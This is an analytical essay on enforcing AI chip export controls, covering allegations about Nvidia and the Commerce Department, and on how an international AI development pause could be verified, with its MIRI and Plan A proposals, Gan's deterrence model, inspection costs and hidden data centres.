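### The allegations about Nvidia and the Commerce Department

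The scandal began in November 2026, when the press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang. American authorities suspect that she was a Chinese spy, which China denies. Jensen Huang resigned that month. He was back in his job by the end of it, when Nvidia announced larger export-control programmes, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

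The allegations about the investigation matter more for enforcement of the controls. A Commerce official told Reuters that in August 2025 Nvidia contacted the department's investigators directly to ask for a meeting. Nvidia reportedly told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it could do so (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). Nvidia replied that it consults officials to answer questions, provide information and ask for guidance. BIS said it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

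The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the staff declined the meeting and that Kessler told them within hours to follow normal procedure. Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the order of events in its headline, but that alone doesn't show that Nvidia caused the pause. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold back while they build a criminal case.

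The allegations extend beyond Megaspeed. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that Commerce investigators became so frustrated with interference by Lutnick and others that they started taking cases to the FBI. Dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). These accounts come from insiders, and outsiders can't check them against the case files. The joint statement, by contrast, praises the department's work under Lutnick and says that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

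The House Democrats' letter also accuses Lutnick of keeping Megaspeed off the Entity List and says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials identified him as the main obstacle. Trump said that Lutnick "might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker. The letter asks whether Lutnick was protecting his family's money, since his former firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, owned a large stake in Nvidia. Lutnick had transferred his interest in the firm to trusts for his adult children. The stake is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that financial interests influenced any decision, and Public Trust Tracker has found no record of a payment to an official in the case.

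Members of both parties have asked for explanations. Republican senator Tom Cotton said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department (Mollman, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, 2026). A White House official replied that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick, who is due to testify to the Senate on 17 December. Representative Lofgren, the ranking Democrat on the House Science Committee, has asked the department's inspector general to investigate conflicts of interest in the Trump administration (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts*, 2026).

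### When the enforcing government has reasons to hold back

The public record shows a government with mixed motives, even if every allegation about Lutnick and Nvidia is false. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms already subject to them. Six weeks later the administration suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue.

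The United States has approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to American records reported by EconoTimes. That is more than six times the middle estimate for the number smuggled in 2024, so American licensing decisions may have affected China's supply more than smuggling did. However, approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered, and they may be less powerful than the smuggled ones.

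There are reasonable arguments for these choices. A trade truce can matter more than a single export rule, and supporters of chip sales say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The government has also strengthened enforcement in some ways. It has posted more officers abroad, and indictments rose from 112 in 2024 to 162 in 2025. This record is consistent with a government that wanted to punish smugglers but also wanted sales, revenue and good relations with Beijing.

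As in Tsebelis's inspection game, a government that expects to lose export revenue or a trade deal by pursuing smugglers will pursue fewer of them, even if the fines are large. Higher pay and independent audits for inspectors don't help when their superiors have decided, for lawful reasons, to postpone a case.

A second enforcement agency can help. If the CBS account is right, investigators could keep some cases going by taking them to the FBI. But the FBI answers to the same president, so Congress and the courts are a stronger check on a decision made at the top. Other countries have even less information because criminal investigations are secret, so they can't tell whether prosecutors are still building a case or officials have suppressed it.

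### The case that leaky controls still worked

Supporters of the controls can accept most of these failures and still argue that the policy slowed China down. At a 50% premium, a buyer gets a third fewer chips for the same money. Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's normal support, which matters in a data centre where parts fail every day. And 140,000 chips is modest for a whole country, since a single large American data centre can hold more.

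Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is useful evidence because, as a chip buyer, he had no obvious reason to praise American policy. But it is only one company's view and predates later licensing changes.

American senators have cited estimates that China's best AI trails America's by six to nine months. That lag could mean the controls worked, but American companies also have more capital and started ahead, so some gap might exist even without controls. Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market, or what they would have built with them.

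Critics, including Jensen Huang, argue that the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. If so, the controls may slow China for some years and then matter less as its own chips improve. When a buyer uses a Chinese chip instead of a smuggled one, smuggling falls and the controls look better enforced, but the buyer has much the same computing power. Smuggling estimates therefore can't show whether the controls are still slowing China.

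## Estimates for an international limit on AI development

No binding international limit on AI development exists. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits what companies may build. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

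Estimates of what it would take to police a limit therefore come from draft agreements, models and comparisons with other technologies.

### Two proposals

Most proposals would control the specialised chips used to train frontier AI. Only a few firms can make these chips or the machines that produce them, so the chips are easier to track than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the inspectors' work into three jobs: checking what known chips are doing, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips.

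One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities they had declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a report on the same design by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

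A new agency with its own inspectors would enforce MIRI's treaty. Members would pay assessed contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling. The United States and China would probably pay the most, as they do at the IAEA. Unlike the IAEA, this agency would have to inspect those two countries more than any others. Either country could pay late to put pressure on the people inspecting it.

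The agency would monitor declared sites continuously. To visit a suspected hidden site, it would need a majority vote of a 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. The country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, but it could reject individual inspectors. The agency could make at most 20 such visits a year to any one country.

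MIRI's draft would attract weaker states mainly by letting members buy AI chips under the agency's supervision, while suppliers would normally have to refuse non-members. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban gave countries a similar reason to join. Richer members could help poorer ones build the capacity to comply, but would not have to. Each member would also need a domestic agency to penalise researchers who broke the rules. As with Resolution 1540, a government could create one on paper without giving it enough staff.

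In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different proposal called Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid racing to superintelligence and delay its development until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls this an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI.

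*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A as a deal in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train AI only in clusters the inspectors have audited. In Gan's own model of such a deal, each country pays for its share of the monitoring. *First look* (Axios, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants all the major powers to join. The project offers other countries more than access to chips: all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

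MIRI would instead ban the publication of research that makes AI more capable. Public research would make breakthroughs harder to hide and give countries with weaker companies a reason to join the agreement. But it would also give a secret project ideas that it would otherwise have to discover or steal.

### How long a pause could last

Gan models how long two rival countries could keep up a pause in frontier AI development when one is six months ahead of the other. Both stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research, and either could secretly resume development. Gan assigns each country a value for each of four outcomes.

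| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time (T) | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both countries race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

These values come from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally if they both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. Developing the technology lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

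Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has a response window of w months. The chance that inspectors find the programme in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country resumes its own development and the two race. This threat is credible because racing is worth more to that country (1.0) than waiting (0.6).

A cheat stands to gain 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and to lose 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. By the deterrence condition from the inspection models, the detection probability has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. In terms of m, the condition is

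m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

Gan calls ξ the temptation to break out. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up, so m has to be at least 0.383/12 = 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months.

Both countries also have to consent to the monitoring. It costs each of them ηm, and neither will pay more than it gains by avoiding a race:

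m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so the upper limit is 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. This exceeds the 0.032 needed for deterrence, so the pause can begin. The model also has a second equilibrium in which both countries race because each expects the other to, so a workable agreement may never form.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. The leader's AI does not improve, so a secret programme has to make the same amount of progress whenever it starts. A programme that starts later has more chips and makes that progress faster.

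| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed to deter | Most the countries will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The two limits meet in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than the agreement is worth.

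If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The model stops there because the pause is due to end after 36 months, and a country that started cheating later could not catch up before the leader resumed work. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need a 13.8-month window from the beginning but have only 12 months, so they never agree. Slow reactions also matter. If the leader takes two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends in month 10.9.

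Plan A's full pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. Limiting the production of chips as well as their use would make that easier, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would limit both. If computing power did not grow at all, the window in Gan's model would not shrink during the pause.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The window starts at 12 months because the follower depends heavily on the leader. Ideas that spread from the leader account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. These ideas help less as the gap closes, so the follower's progress slows. A country with strong research of its own would not slow down in this way. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper.

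Even a modest improvement in the follower's research would end cooperation much sooner. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If that rises to about 7%, cooperation ends in month 8 instead of month 18.9. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which China has at least 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or more than 5%. If China is the follower, Gan's main example probably overstates how long cooperation would last.

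When two countries are at the same level, one that cheats takes the lead immediately. The other country's time to respond depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If it takes six months, the countries never reach an agreement.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Plan A addresses this by letting companies in other countries catch up, but in Gan's model, the closer the rivals are, the less time they have to respond to cheating.

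### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 depends on numbers that Gan chose. There is no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan describes the dates as consequences of these inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

The result is very sensitive to how dangerous a race would be. In the scenario that Gan used to set up the technical side of the model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the figure in the main example. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to restart one isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so cooperation becomes possible in month 6.1, but it ends in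 month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement lasts only a few days.

In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader resumes work and still reaches the final level first. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, even though the follower gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it against its rival.

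Deterring a rational government is also a low standard of safety. A government might value control more than Gan assumes and try anyway, and with a 32% chance of detection, 68% of attempts would succeed. For only 10% to succeed, m would have to be 0.19 at the start, more than three times the level the countries would pay for.

The assumed cost of monitoring, however, seems high. Even at the start, monitoring takes up 57% of what each country gains from the agreement, whereas Coe and Vaynman regard inspection budgets as usually negligible. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, cooperation would last to the end of the model's range. The shrinking window would then matter much less, provided that spending more on monitoring raised the chance of detection.

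### What inspections would cost

Baker compared the inspection of AI chips with the IAEA's work on three rough measures.

| Measure | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inspections | 2,900 a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centres to inspect |
| Items examined each year | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Lost production, as a share of world output | 0.002% | 0.006% |

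Baker concluded that the burden would be less than ten times the IAEA's, and possibly lighter than the IAEA's. Inspectors can keep it low by checking a random sample of registered chips, much as the IAEA samples containers of nuclear material. Baker allowed for growth by assuming that 2.5 billion chips might exist. If 10,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count were missing, a sample of about 4,650 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to repeat the check regularly, and it would not detect chips that were never registered.

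Baker calls these 2023 calculations extremely rough. They also apply much better to a limit on the largest data centres than to MIRI's treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Many of these contain no AI chips, but MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would apply to even smaller sites. At 2,900 visits a year, inspectors would need three to ten years to visit 10,000 to 30,000 sites once. MIRI would therefore require countries to concentrate their chips in fewer places.

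Inspecting 335 to 1,325 data centres would cost €44 million to €172 million a year at the IAEA's average of about €130,000 per facility. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimates that a body to enforce AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. The estimates are not independent, because Curl also used the IAEA as a model. But even $500 million is well under 1% of the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies plan to spend on data centres.

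Curl suggests that such a body could raise about $10 million a year by charging some 45 leading AI companies for audits. Curl would also tie members' contributions to what they gain from the organisation. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges countries by the size of their merchant fleets. The obvious equivalent for AI, a charge on computing power, would give governments another reason to leave chips off the register.

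These budgets don't include the cost of inventing the equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of monitoring:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little preparation, but nobody can be sure how well they would work. Much of the technology for the first three does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined opponent. Countries might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough to monitor.

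Curl considers politics a larger obstacle than money. A few countries control the supply of AI chips, and they have little reason to hand that power to an international agency when they can set the rules themselves.

### Hidden data centres

Better equipment at declared sites does not help if the violation happens elsewhere. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat would choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching misuse in a declared data centre but a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the agreement's overall chance of detecting a violation is only 20%. A violator could also commit several smaller violations by different routes. Gan's condition holds only if the chance of detection is at least 32% on every route.

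Hidden sites are likely to be the weakest point in enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten found that outsiders can usually detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, mainly from satellite images, unless someone deliberately hides it. Much smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings.

The 10,000 figure comes from one analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden, although they think the largest would be hard to hide.

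Whether this is good enough depends on the agreement's limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would limit one training run to between 10²⁴ operations, which is MIRI's limit, and 10²⁷. If chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, a hidden site could complete runs of these sizes in the following times.

| Limit on one training run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
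|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

MIRI sets its limit low to leave a margin for error, so one run just above it is unlikely to be disastrous. But inspectors could not rely on finding every site capable of such a run. The limit of 10²⁷ is much closer to the scale outsiders can detect, because a site would need far more than 10,000 chips to exceed it within a year. However, it leaves a smaller margin if dangerous AI turns out to need less computing than expected.

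Supporters of a chip-based agreement can reply that inspectors would not have to search for hidden sites forever. If they tracked every new chip from the factory, violators would have only the chips they had hidden before the agreement began. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would be enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 each. The smuggling of AI chips to China also suggests that some new chips would escape tracking.

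### Falling compute needs

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less computing. A fixed limit therefore becomes less protective over time, and lowering the limit would extend it to smaller sites, which are harder to find. If the computing needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in a little over three years and about 300 by the end of a five-year pause.

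Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make the search for hidden sites fail first. The other two jobs are less affected, because inspectors can monitor every known chip no matter how few a violation requires, and chip factories are still few and large.

MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of the agency lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. It would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better chips. To enforce the ban, the agency could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large amount of computing power to develop a frontier model.

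An agency could keep track of 150 people. But other people might discover a more efficient method, and Gan's model assumes that AI systems will do more of the research over time, in which case a secret project would need fewer experts. Tracking scientists who have done nothing wrong would also be a considerable intrusion, and some governments might use it as an excuse to watch people for other reasons.

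Under Plan A, inspectors could lower the limit when researchers published a more efficient method, but anyone with a hidden data centre would learn about the method at the same time as the inspectors.

### Exposed secrets

A data centre may contain valuable AI models, a company's training methods and private information about millions of users. Governments may also use the same chips for military work. Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections fail when they reveal too much therefore applies strongly to AI. Gan's cost of monitoring doesn't include the losses from revealing such information. If those losses were as large as the direct cost, the total would double and the countries in the model would never agree.

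Baker and colleagues hope to avoid much of this with devices that check whether a computer is following the rules and report only the result. Each government would have to trust that a rival had not tampered with the device and that the device did not secretly copy anything. A chip made by a supplier that one side distrusts raises the same problem.

Governments have accepted serious risks of this kind before. Baker points out that nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed a weaker one. Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could extend quickly if they became more worried. This would let them learn what inspections reveal while the stakes are lower, but it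 would take time that they may not have.

Plan A removes some secrets by publishing the research, but it would still expose the locations of data centres, which would help an attacker choose targets. The AI Futures Project intends this vulnerability, because it wants the two countries to enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing power. A government that expects war may find this vulnerability much harder to accept than the loss of trade secrets.

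### Responding to a violation

Technical studies of AI monitoring usually do not go beyond detection. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should happen after a violation is detected, and Baker and colleagues leave enforcement out of their study.

Under MIRI's draft, an accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. This is far quicker than the IAEA's procedure, though a hidden site of 10,000 chips could finish a banned training run in the meantime. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

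Any member with credible evidence could take such action as a last resort, even against a country that had never joined, and the council would review the decision afterwards. This avoids a veto, but it lets a powerful state act on mistaken intelligence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear power might well break that promise after an attack on its data centres.

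Under Plan A, the threat to destroy computing power would apply mainly to the United States and China, whose largest data centres are easy to find. Neither could strike a hidden site without knowing its location, so each would have to threaten the other's declared data centres instead.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader on its blog objected that China might benefit even from a failed covert project, because the agreement would have slowed the United States in the meantime.

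This objection matters because, in Gan's estimates, if inspectors catch one country cheating, the two countries race, as they would have without an agreement. The violator loses only the benefits of the pause and its share of the monitoring costs, so a government that cared little about the pause would risk very little by joining in bad faith. Iklé's criticism of responses that only restore the balance also applies here.

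A penalty that left a cheating country worse off than it would have been in a race would make cooperation easier to sustain. If the penalty were worth 1 on Gan's scale, the detection probability needed would fall from 32% to 22%, and cooperation could last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. Confiscating some of the violator's chips might be such a penalty for a small country. But the United States and China are the most likely to attempt a breakout, and no other country could force either of them to hand over its chips.
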